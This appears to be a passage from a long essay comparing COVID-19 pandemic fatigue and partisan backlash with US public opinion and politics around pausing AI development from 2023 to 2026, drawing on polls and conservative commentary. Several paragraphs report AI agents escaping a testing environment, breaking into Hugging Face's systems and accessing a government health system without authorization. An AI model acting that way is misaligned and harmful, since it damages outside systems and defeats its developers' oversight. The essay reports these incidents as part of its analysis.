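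Fatigue should also affect behavior, and behavior did change. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a worldwide assessment covering March to December 2020, which used surveys from 14 countries and phone-location data from 124. After the researchers adjusted for how strict the rules were, they found that physical distancing fell by about 15% over roughly the first six months and then recovered slightly, while mask wearing kept rising. Fatigue would produce this pattern, because wearing a mask takes little effort and gets easier with practice, while avoiding friends gets harder the longer it lasts. But people may also have become less afraid or learned to go out more safely, and the researchers did not measure fatigue directly.

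Distancing declined further in rich countries than in poor ones, so financial hardship was probably not the main cause. It declined less where people tended to trust strangers. Trust in institutions made no clear difference, perhaps because distancing for months seems pointless unless other people do it too.

*Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* reports on a Dutch study that followed 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022. Their support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the outbreak and the strictness of policy, rather than simply declining over time. Their self-reported adherence was more stable. But the expected length of a restriction may matter more than its scope. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people were less willing to accept a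 lockdown the longer it was to last, while its scope had little effect.

That is only a mild warning for AI measures with no end date, such as the Sanders data center moratorium, because the Germans were judging how long they themselves would have to stay home.

### Denmark's early exit

If long, strict rules tire people, a government can limit fatigue by loosening them whenever it safely can. Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States* draws roughly this lesson from the eight-country surveys, and Denmark came close to following it. The government closed schools and much of public life in March 2020 but began sending young children back in mid-April. It imposed a long lockdown the following winter. From March 2021, a parliamentary committee could block most new restrictions. In September 2021, with most adults vaccinated, the government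 stopped classifying COVID-19 as a critical threat to society and ended its last restrictions. It brought back the COVID certificate in November and ordered some closures in December, but lifted nearly all of these rules on February 1, 2022, while infections were still very high.

Before the pandemic, Danes trusted their government and one another more than most Europeans did. During the first three weeks of the 2020 lockdown, trust in political institutions rose even among unemployed people, who had the most to lose from the economic damage. Pandemic fatigue among Danes increased from October 2020 to March 2021 and then fell until September, according to *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*. The government was loosening the rules as fatigue fell, but the weather was also improving and people were getting vaccinated, so the government's timing cannot account for the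 whole decline. Fatigue also fell that summer in Germany, where the government was more cautious.

High trust did not prevent conflict in Denmark. In November 2020 the government ordered farmers to kill all their mink because a mutated form of the virus was spreading among the animals. It then admitted that it had no legal authority to order this for healthy herds outside the infected areas. Farmers drove hundreds of tractors into the cities in protest, and the affair eventually led to an early election in November 2022. Even so, the governing Social Democrats won a larger share of the vote than at any election since 2001. Voters could apparently blame the government for an unlawful order without turning against its whole pandemic response.

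### How much the American parties added

Dislike of the restrictions may not have been unusually common in the United States. In Pew's 2024 survey, 38% of Americans said their area should have had fewer restrictions, and 38% of Swiss voters opposed the COVID-19 law in 2023. The match is partly a coincidence, since the Americans were judging past local rules and the Swiss were deciding whether to keep some powers in reserve. Still, these figures give little reason to think that Americans were far more hostile to restrictions than the Swiss.

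The Swiss People's Party, the one large party that took up the opponents' cause, had won about a quarter of the vote in the previous national election and could not win alone. Many of those who voted no in 2023 must therefore normally support another party or none. The dissatisfied Americans, however, were mostly Republicans. They were a national minority of similar size, but they made up most of their party, which controlled most state legislatures and could pass the limits on health officials' powers there.

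Fatigue can explain protests against a second winter of closed schools, but not the American fight over masks, since people in other countries got used to wearing them. Cues from political leaders and other elites explain that fight better.

This comparison has serious limits. Switzerland and Denmark were included because majorities there kept supporting restrictions, and other multiparty countries had a harder time. Austria's mandate helped a far-right party, and Canada's Conservatives replaced their leader with one who had backed the truckers. Countries also differed in how many people died, how strict the rules were and how generously governments compensated people who lost work. The eight-country surveys avoid the problem of picking favorable cases, but they began in September 2020, after Americans had already divided. They can show that fatigue led to discontent in every country, but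 not how much weaker the American backlash would have been under other leaders.

A pause on AI training would probably avoid most of the resentment that came from living under COVID-19 restrictions. It would be less protected from the resentment that political parties stirred up, because a party leader can turn a policy into a test of loyalty even when it barely affects supporters.

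## Calls to slow AI and the public's answer, 2023 to 2026

When an open letter called for a six-month pause by AI laboratories in March 2023, few American politicians had a known position on slowing AI that their supporters could adopt. By mid-September 2026, the president had called the danger a hoax. In between, pollsters asked Americans many times about slowing or regulating AI. Most respondents favored caution, though the size of the majority depended on how the question was worded.

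### From an open letter to national news

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the 2023 letter, whose signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. No major laboratory stopped training, and no government imposed a moratorium. A few months later, Vox wrote that suggesting a slowdown had been practically taboo within the tech industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had argued that people in liberal democracies were better off cheering for his company than for authoritarian governments.

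Altman had changed his position by September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post was viewed more than 172 million times, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist still at Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

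Days later, Dario Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing the frontier. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes its central claim, that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk agreed with him. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had paused some of its training, also canceled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

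President Trump dismissed the warnings and said that the United States was leading China in AI and should keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries could regulate themselves, and Vice President JD Vance said that companies that thought they were building Frankenstein should stop. House Democrats wanted Congress to cancel a planned recess and pass AI rules. The party split was not complete, as Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models. But Republican voters had now heard from their party's leader that slowing down meant losing to China. Trump took this position before any law had slowed AI development, whereas in 2020 he turned against the stay-at-home orders about a month after most of them began.

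### What pollsters asked

Much of the early polling came from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that TIME says advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. In August 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the institute, and 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down while 8% wanted to speed it up. In June 2024, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal few people would oppose.

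Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported the institute's poll of January 19–21, 2025. Among the approaches offered, 73% of respondents, including 74% in each party, chose one that would make companies adopt safety measures and get approval from a government board before releasing advanced models. Only 7% chose an approach that would regulate users but not developers.

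The institute's wording probably raised support for its position, but other pollsters have found similar majorities. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly ran the December 2025 poll in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Eight in 10 registered voters in that poll favored a careful approach, and 2 in 10 favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Other pollsters have mostly not found the perfect agreement between the parties that the institute found.

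Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked a national sample in April 2025 whether the government should strictly regulate AI. Overall, 58% agreed, as did 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Party had no significant effect after the researchers accounted for ideology, age, education and other characteristics. Because ideology and party overlap heavily, that adjustment may hide a partisan difference that matters politically. Republican politicians will respond to Republican voters who oppose regulation, even when those voters oppose it because they are conservative.

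Several polls coincided with the September 2026 debate. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on September 16–18 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which found that Americans generally wanted to slow AI development, very few wanted to stop it completely, and their views did not closely follow party. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

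Support for a pause, as opposed to a slowdown, varies widely with the wording of the question. CBS found almost no support for stopping AI completely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, gave respondents four options. In that poll, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll offered only two choices, and 48% preferred banning the development of more powerful AI while 18% preferred no regulation at all. The Quinnipiac option is the closest to an actual pause proposal, and its result suggests that advocates of a pause start with a substantial minority and would have to win over people who want something milder.

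### Whether a party gap is opening

Two more polls from 2026 give results by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table gives the percentage in each party who chose the more cautious answer.

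| Poll | Date | Cautious answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 2024 | Prefer a careful approach to being first | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| AI Policy Institute | January 2025 | Require safety measures and approval before release | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| AI Policy Institute | January 2025 | Have Congress authorize the US AI Safety Institute | 63 | 48 | 15 |
| UMass Amherst | April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66 | 54 | 12 |
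| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Navigator | October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74 | 61 | 13 |

The questions in the table differ, so the results do not establish that the parties agreed in 2024 and have been moving apart since. The same respondents, on the same days in January 2025, showed no party gap on safety rules in general but a 15-point gap on a particular federal agency, which the Biden administration had set up. The Annenberg question was about what the government has done, which in early 2026 gave Democrats an opportunity to criticize a Republican administration. The most recent gap in the table is also about the same size as the one from April 2025.

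Polls that repeat a question in the same words give better evidence of a trend. Between late 2023 and December 2025, the share of voters who told Fox they were extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points to 63%. It rose 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have risen less among Republicans. By contrast, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell most among Republicans, from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, though they are still the most trusting group.

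Neither series includes a question about the pace of AI. Without an earlier poll using the same question, the AP-NORC figures cannot show whether Trump's remarks changed Republican opinion. But about two weeks after he rejected a slowdown, just over half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. So far the parties differ in degree, with a majority of each on the cautious side, as was also true of pandemic precautions in March 2020.

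Polls that repeated the same questions also show that alarm about AI has not grown steadily. Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives barely changed between March and September 2026, despite the events of that summer. In March, 57% of the 6,594 respondents to Blue Rose Research (2026) already thought AI was moving too fast, and only 2% thought it was moving too slowly.

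The importance people attach to AI has changed much more. The share of Americans who put it among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, according to Navigator Research. That was still far below the 61% who chose the cost of living. Politicians have more reason to fight over an issue that voters consider important, so the September debate may have made polarization more likely even if it changed few opinions.

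The Annenberg survey gives a hint of how quickly this could happen. In it, 73% of Democrats said Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI, while 68% of Republicans said she would have done a worse one. Most respondents were probably relying on elite cues, judging the two politicians without knowing what Harris's AI policy would have been.

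Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

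Democratic candidates have an incentive to make AI regulation their issue. Hart Research polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states between October 26 and November 3, 2026. According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), 88% wanted the next presidential nominee to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year, and 83% wanted the nominee to refuse campaign money from AI companies. A group that supports regulation presented the findings to Democratic strategists on November 7. Interviewing ended on the day of the midterm elections, so the poll does not capture any effect of the election results. If Democrats make regulation a party cause, Republican voters who now want more of it will hear about it mainly from Democrats.

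### Support before anyone has paid

Thermostatic opinion is the tendency of the public to want less of a policy once government supplies more of it, and the reverse. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out the model in 1995, using American opinion on government spending. It comes down to a subtraction:

*R* = *W* − *P*

*W* is the amount of a policy that a person wants, *P* is the current amount, and *R* is *W* minus *P*. When a pollster asks whether there should be more or less regulation of AI, the answer shows only whether *R* is positive or negative.

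Suppose AI regulation is scored from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a total ban), and present policy is a 1. Three voters want levels of 3, 5 and 9. All three tell a pollster they want more regulation, although the first would be content with incident reports and the third wants a ban. If Congress then passes a pause that amounts to a 7, the first two will say there is too much regulation and only the third will still want more, even though none of them has changed their mind.

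Judging by the Annenberg survey, a strong new law might bring Republicans close to a majority who think there is too much AI regulation. In the survey, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 39% said it had done about the right amount and 7% said it had done too much. Those who said "about the right amount" would presumably think a strong new law went too far. Together with those who already said "too much", they would make up 46% of Republicans, and only about one in ten of those who now say "too little" would have to join them to form a majority. Among Democrats, the same two groups add up to only 23%.

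The thermostatic model depends on people noticing the policy, and most might not notice a halt to training at a few companies. The amount of regulation people want can also rise. Navigator found that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, and the summer's incidents may well be the reason. A thermostatic change is not itself a backlash, but it would give politicians who wanted to organize one more people to recruit.

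The other difficulty is that few pollsters have asked people what they would give up for a more cautious approach to AI. Several have presented slower development as the drawback, but the majority who already think AI is developing too fast would consider that a benefit. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

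Many people do mind slowing AI if it means falling behind another country. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first. This split is striking when the stated danger is the end of humanity. Some may think the danger is real but remote, or that it would be worse if China built the technology first.

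The Fox poll also mentioned China, and 8 in 10 respondents still favored caution. However, its cautious option did not mention losing the lead, so respondents could assume that the United States would be careful and stay ahead. Many Americans seem to want both. In the CBS poll, most respondents thought the country must develop AI faster than China, but the general preference was to slow down. A slowdown that China joined could satisfy both wishes, but people would have to choose if only the United States paused. The AP-NORC poll suggests that this choice would divide the parties, because Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition with countries like China as highly important.

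None of these comparisons is a survey experiment. To measure how drawbacks affect support, a pollster would describe the same pause to everyone, tell a randomly chosen half about its drawbacks, and compare the answers. The German researchers who varied the length of a hypothetical lockdown did something similar. The Politico and Fox polls used different samples and different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much support falls when people are told the drawbacks.

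Other drawbacks of a pause would probably matter too. Opponents' strongest argument would be about medicine. Half of Navigator's respondents chose health and science as one of the two things about AI that made them most hopeful. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and the parties barely differed. Politicians would find it much harder to dismiss a patient group that blamed a pause for delaying a treatment than an AI company complaining about its profits.

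Lost growth is a weaker argument against slowing AI, at least for now. Only 19% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to help the overall economy, and 38% expected it to hurt. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. People who think AI threatens their work may not mind a delay. Their view could change if many workers lost their jobs during a pause.

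Even among frequent AI users, 62% in Navigator's poll wanted more regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. However, these respondents have not yet lost anything to regulation.

### Trust in AI companies and AI scientists

Distrust of AI companies is one reason support for regulation is so broad. In the August 2023 poll, 82% of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Three years later, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Gallup's measure of trust in businesses that use AI, a much larger group, fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. CBS News links this distrust directly to the demand for government restrictions.

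Americans are less sure who should regulate AI. Navigator let respondents choose up to three bodies they trusted most to do it. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%, while AI companies and an international organization had 21% each. Fox allowed only one answer, and the options it reported did not include independent experts. There, 28% chose the tech industry, slightly more than chose state governments or Congress. Many people evidently prefer independent experts when a poll lists them as an option.

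The public does not have a high opinion of AI scientists, though. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, by Walter, Ophir and colleagues, including researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, used a national panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It measured whether people saw each group as credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct its mistakes and beneficial to society. AI scientists scored lowest on nearly every measure, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*. The difference was especially large on unintended consequences, where AI scientists averaged 2.33 on a five-point scale in 2025, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists.

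Views of AI scientists were also less politicized than views of the other two groups. Before the president called the warnings a hoax, lead author Dror Walter said that AI had not been politicized in the United States, "at least not yet".

Health experts had broad public confidence when the pandemic began, but AI scientists start with little confidence from anyone, so they could hardly lose as much over a pause. That low confidence even helps the case for a pause, because people who think AI researchers are careless about consequences have a good reason to want the government to restrain them.

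Low trust makes a pause harder to maintain. A pause meant to last until AI is safe can end only when someone judges that it is, and that judgment would depend heavily on AI scientists, many of whom have worked for the companies. Opponents can also use distrust of the industry to argue against a slowdown. When Amodei and Altman called for one, the conservative magazine National Review suggested that both men stood to gain if regulation entrenched their companies as market leaders, The Week reports. A voter who believes this could oppose a pause because they dislike AI companies.

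## Two lessons the American right has drawn from COVID for AI

Many American conservatives came out of the pandemic convinced that experts, officials and large companies had misled them without facing consequences. By September 2026, that belief was contributing to opposite positions on AI. Some conservatives saw warnings about AI as another false alarm from the same kind of people. Others thought technology companies were now deciding what risks everyone else should bear, and wanted elected governments to restrain those companies.

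### AI warnings as another COVID panic

People worried about AI compared it to COVID before their opponents did. In February 2026, RealClearWorld (2026) ran a reply to an essay that had likened AI to the early moments of the pandemic. The reply complained that such warnings lacked specifics, and that the essay described no way for AI to cause harm except by taking jobs. By September, when human extinction was in the headlines, conservative columnists were using the comparison to accuse people who worried about AI.

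Gary Bauer, who sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2000, asks in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) whether the panic over AI is "this election year's COVID". In his telling, the virus was real and killed many vulnerable people, but Democratic governors used it as an excuse to shut down the economy and change election laws, and Trump lost. He writes that the economy is now strong again and that, shortly before the midterm elections, Americans are suddenly hearing that nobody should build data centers and that AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Bauer accepts that AI has dangers and thinks caution is prudent. But he believes the United States is in a race it cannot leave, and that China would benefit if the country abruptly slowed down.

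In his September 24 Townhall column, Victor Davis Hanson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, places COVID and AI in a series of panics that includes the "population bomb" of the 1960s, nuclear winter, global warming and #MeToo. He argues that several of them began as legitimate concerns and turned into hysteria once they were politically useful. He grants that COVID killed more than a million Americans and warranted serious concern at first, but he complains that officials then closed schools although children were in little danger, oversold the vaccines and ruined hundreds of thousands of small businesses.

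In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) adds a legal argument against regulating AI as a single technology. He thinks AI is a tool with different uses in defense, commerce and medicine, and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers in each field. He says that Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, had just taken similar positions. But in the post he quotes, Khan writes that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts" while they enforce existing laws, so she does not seem to share his view that existing laws are enough.

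The least partisan version comes from the Brownstone Institute, which opponents of lockdowns founded in 2021. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Roger Bate recalls that he used to expect fears of AI to fade as fears of railways and bicycles had, but COVID changed his mind about institutions. He argues that when faced with uncertainty, they chose the most drastic measures based on worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes. He thinks this happens because institutions reward overconfidence more than humility, above all when they believe everything is at stake, and not because experts are unusually flawed people. He calls the result the oversight paradox: governments and international bodies are the most likely to hold the power to slow or halt AI, but their recent conduct gives the least reason to trust them with it.

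These writers say that experts exaggerate, that emergencies enlarge the state, that the alarm is an election tactic, and that China gains from any pause. These claims do not depend on one another, so a person could easily accept the last and reject the other three.

### Whether the experts exaggerate

Skeptics often begin with earlier predictions of disaster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) recalls that a British prime minister expected the next war after World War I to wipe out European civilization. He also quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a nuclear world war. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* cites a pundit who forecast in 2019 that a pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, whereas COVID killed 7 million over three years.

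That last example is weaker than it looks, because the pundit was too pessimistic but not absurdly so. Seven million is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, including deaths that official counts missed.

A more basic problem with the record is that it would look reassuring whether or not such dangers are real, because if an alarm about the end of civilization had been right, nobody would be around to add it to the list. Some alarms also came to nothing because people acted on them. Hanson ridicules the fear of nuclear war in the 1980s, then credits Reagan with negotiating a missile treaty that reduced the danger. This is the prevention paradox, in which a precaution that works removes the evidence that it was needed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*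 (2026), which is skeptical of technological doom in general, concedes that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, apart from the pattern. A long run of false alarms is still a good reason to demand evidence for the next alarm.

Pandemic modeling offers a closer comparison. The Dossier's *Bill Gates Declares An AI Pandemic* (2026), a reply to an essay on AI by Gates, recalls that he had funded an Imperial College London model that projected millions of American deaths without sweeping lockdowns. The model's March 2020 estimate was 2.2 million deaths if neither governments nor individuals did anything to avoid infection. More than a million Americans died even with restrictions, voluntary caution and, later, vaccines, so the modelers did not wildly overstate the danger of the virus. The model's weak point was its assumption that people would not act on their own to avoid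 infection. Most of the fall in Americans' visits to businesses in 2020 was voluntary, so attributing the whole gap between 2.2 million deaths and the actual number to lockdowns credits them with much that people would have done anyway.

Like that model, AI warnings describe what happens if nobody intervenes, so a good outcome after an intervention does little to show whether the warning was right. Most people also cannot check the reasoning for themselves. But the pandemic modelers had much better data. They could estimate from actual cases how fast the virus spread and what share of infected people died, and within weeks they could compare their projections with death counts. The researcher Evan Hubinger had no such data for his estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, which is his own judgment about an event that has never happened.

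Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly asked where estimates of AI risk came from. In it, the linguist Emily Bender objects that news coverage treats people in the industry as the experts and sidelines its critics. On this point AI warnings deserve more suspicion than pandemic models did. Macedo and Lee accused health experts of claiming too much certainty. AI warnings are less open to that charge, because someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10% thinks it will probably not happen.

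Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, goes much further than Prospect. He told Fox News that predictions of extinction have "no rooting in a technical reality" and come from a "doomsday cult" in the AI laboratories, according to Townhall (2026). Palantir sells AI products, so Sankar has a commercial interest in the question too. He spoke about two months after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

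Besides that breach, a court filing by Florida's attorney general cites attempted hacks of US government sites and an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department system, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. The filing also refers to reports of tens of thousands of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, though many were presumably trivial.

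These incidents are evidence for part of the warning, that AI could escape its developers' control. A skeptic could call that danger hypothetical when the 2023 open letter called for a pause, but by the autumn of 2026 agents had repeatedly entered outside systems without authorization. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could overpower humanity, and they don't support any particular probability. The reported harm was the kind human hackers also cause. No catastrophe has followed from AI systems breaking their limits, whereas in early 2020 doctors could already see the virus killing people and were unsure how many it would kill.

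The Trump administration took part of the danger seriously before the Hugging Face breach. Hanson's column reports that in June officials ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, Mythos and Fable 5, whose cybersecurity risks the company had publicized. Hanson mentions the ban because AI companies and safety advocates objected to it, which he takes as a sign that their fears are insincere. The ban is at least as good a sign that officials who dismiss talk of extinction do not regard all warnings about AI as hype.

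### Emergency powers

Bate writes that authorities rarely give up extraordinary powers willingly. The American record partly supports him. Most restrictions had ended by the spring of 2022, but legislatures and courts had to force some of the changes. Politicians of both parties also find reasons to keep emergency powers they like, and these can outlast the emergency. In March 2020 the Trump administration used a public health law to expel migrants at the border without the usual procedures. Republican-led states went to court to keep the policy, which stayed in force until May 2023.

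This counts against some AI measures more than others. The Dossier describes Gates as asking for national and global regulators, jobs legally reserved for humans, taxes on AI use and robots, and a domestic apparatus with authority over everything from schools to elections. That would expand government enormously. Halting training at a few companies would require less, but officials would still need to know where the largest computing facilities are and what they are running. This is close to the centralized control over computation that Bate fears.

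*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) lists a new Department of Artificial Intelligence among the main provisions of the Sanders-Casar bill. The bill's pause can't end until that department is ready, so slow work by officials would extend the pause. Someone who remembers "15 days" turning into months would have good reason to object.

Bate's alternative is less convincing. He trusts private firms more than governments because lawsuits, competition and reputation correct their mistakes. These often work for ordinary harms, but nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone with a claim. Several AI executives also say that competition stops them from slowing down alone, an argument Bate himself describes at the start of his essay. His experience of COVID better supports a pause with a fixed end date and a vote to renew it than no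 pause.

### The election and China

The alarm about AI doesn't look like an election tactic, because it didn't start with Democrats or close to an election. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, and the call for a six-month pause came out in a year with no federal election. A security breach at an AI company and a 27-year-old employee's resignation set off the September debate.

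Politicians did choose how to use them. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill six weeks before the midterms. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican who also wants some AI rules, may well have been right when he said that "the Democrats clearly are trying to politicize this".

Bauer's account of 2020 has the same weakness. Most states, including many with Republican governors, had stay-at-home orders by the end of March, so Democratic governors did not act alone. Bauer also says the changes to voting rules made it far easier to cheat, but no court or audit found fraud that could have changed the result.

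The claim about China has almost nothing to do with COVID, and it would still matter if every warning about AI were correct. Bauer cites experts who put China six to nine months behind the United States. By those estimates, if China kept going, a single delay of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed, would use up between about a fifth and a half of the American lead. Repeated delays could use up all of it, and an open-ended American pause would do so within a year.

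Bauer compares a pause to American scientists refusing to work on the Manhattan Project because atomic weapons might destroy the world. But the scientists who built the bomb expected the United States to control it. The dispute over superintelligence is about whether anyone could control it, and if nobody could, building it first would be worth little. Bauer's argument is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but much weaker if China joined.

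### The same distrust, aimed at technology companies

Many of the writers who see a repeat of COVID also distrust the AI companies. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, David Strom (2026) calls the alarm about AI "the COVID playbook", meaning that frightened people will accept things they would normally refuse. He thinks the companies want an industry cartel that is too big to fail, and that Democrats want control over what AI presents as true. He also sees real dangers in AI, and the first he names is that whoever controls the models could distort or erase history.

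That reasoning can easily lead to wanting rules for the companies, as it does for the broadcaster Shannon Joy. She writes in *No Dice*, on the newsletter shannonjoyradio, "Last time it was COVID lockdown tyranny, this time it's tech tyranny." On this view, the error of 2020 was to let unelected health officials decide what the public must put up with, and technology executives are now doing the same. A reader commenting on Bate's essay combines the two fears, predicting that AI will run a system of digital passes like the paper vaccine cards of the pandemic. One comment is not a measure of public opinion, but it shows that a person can resent the lockdowns and dread AI for the same reason.

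This position has more support in the history of the pandemic than it may seem. Technology companies enforced some of the official health guidance. In April 2021 YouTube took down a video of DeSantis discussing the virus with critics of lockdowns, because it contradicted health authorities on masks for children. Conservatives who remember such removals have little reason to trust the same industry with more powerful tools.

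The distrust predates COVID, though. Josh Hawley was already investigating Google in 2017, as Missouri's attorney general. During the pandemic he asked the Justice Department to investigate states that limited worship while allowing mass protests, and he later opposed Biden's vaccine mandates. But in April 2020 he proposed that the federal government pay 80% of workers' wages, up to a limit, until the emergency ended. His bill with Blumenthal to require testing of AI systems fits this record of using government against large companies and for workers at least as well as it fits any lesson from lockdowns.

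Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, devoted his podcast to the virus in January 2020, when few politicians of either party were paying attention, and blamed the Chinese government. But he later gave airtime to opponents of vaccines and mandates. He evidently objects to particular people having power, not to alarm itself, and he now counts AI executives among those people.

### The ban on state AI laws

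Republicans had to choose between these positions in 2025, when the House passed Trump's main budget bill with a clause barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Few people had noticed the clause. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterwards that she hadn't known about it and would have voted no if she had, because it violated states' rights.

Opposition grew quickly once the bill reached the Senate, as Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders opposing the ban. Hawley was among the first senators to reject it, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin joined him. With 53 seats, Republicans could lose only three of their own votes if every Democrat was opposed. Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main supporter, then negotiated a compromise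 with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws. Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate passed it 99 to 1 on July 1.

The vote makes opposition to the ban look broader than it was. By then everyone knew the ban would fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The outcome had depended on how many Republicans would rebel beforehand, and a handful was enough.

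Several of the rebels had also been among the loudest opponents of COVID restrictions. Paul repeatedly attacked Anthony Fauci in Senate hearings, Johnson publicized claims of vaccine injuries, and Greene ran up fines for refusing to wear a mask in the House chamber. But Cruz had introduced bills against mask mandates and vaccine passports in 2021, so we can't infer a Republican's position on AI from their opposition to COVID rules.

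Most of these Republicans were not trying to slow AI down either. The governors praised Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" in the same letter. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who campaigned against the ban, wanted "light touch" regulation and protection for children. A group of Christian ministers who had urged the White House in May to be cautious wrote that "we do not want to see the AI revolution slowing". Joe Allen, a writer on Bannon's podcast, was more hostile and called it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. They all believed that states should be able to protect people from a powerful industry.

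Trump returned to the subject with an executive order that December. The order directed the Justice Department to review "onerous" state AI laws, and states that kept them could face lawsuits or lose federal money for high-speed internet, according to WLRN's *DeSantis and Florida's House Differ on AI Legislation* (2026). Florida's Republican governor went ahead with his plans anyway.

### DeSantis on COVID and on AI

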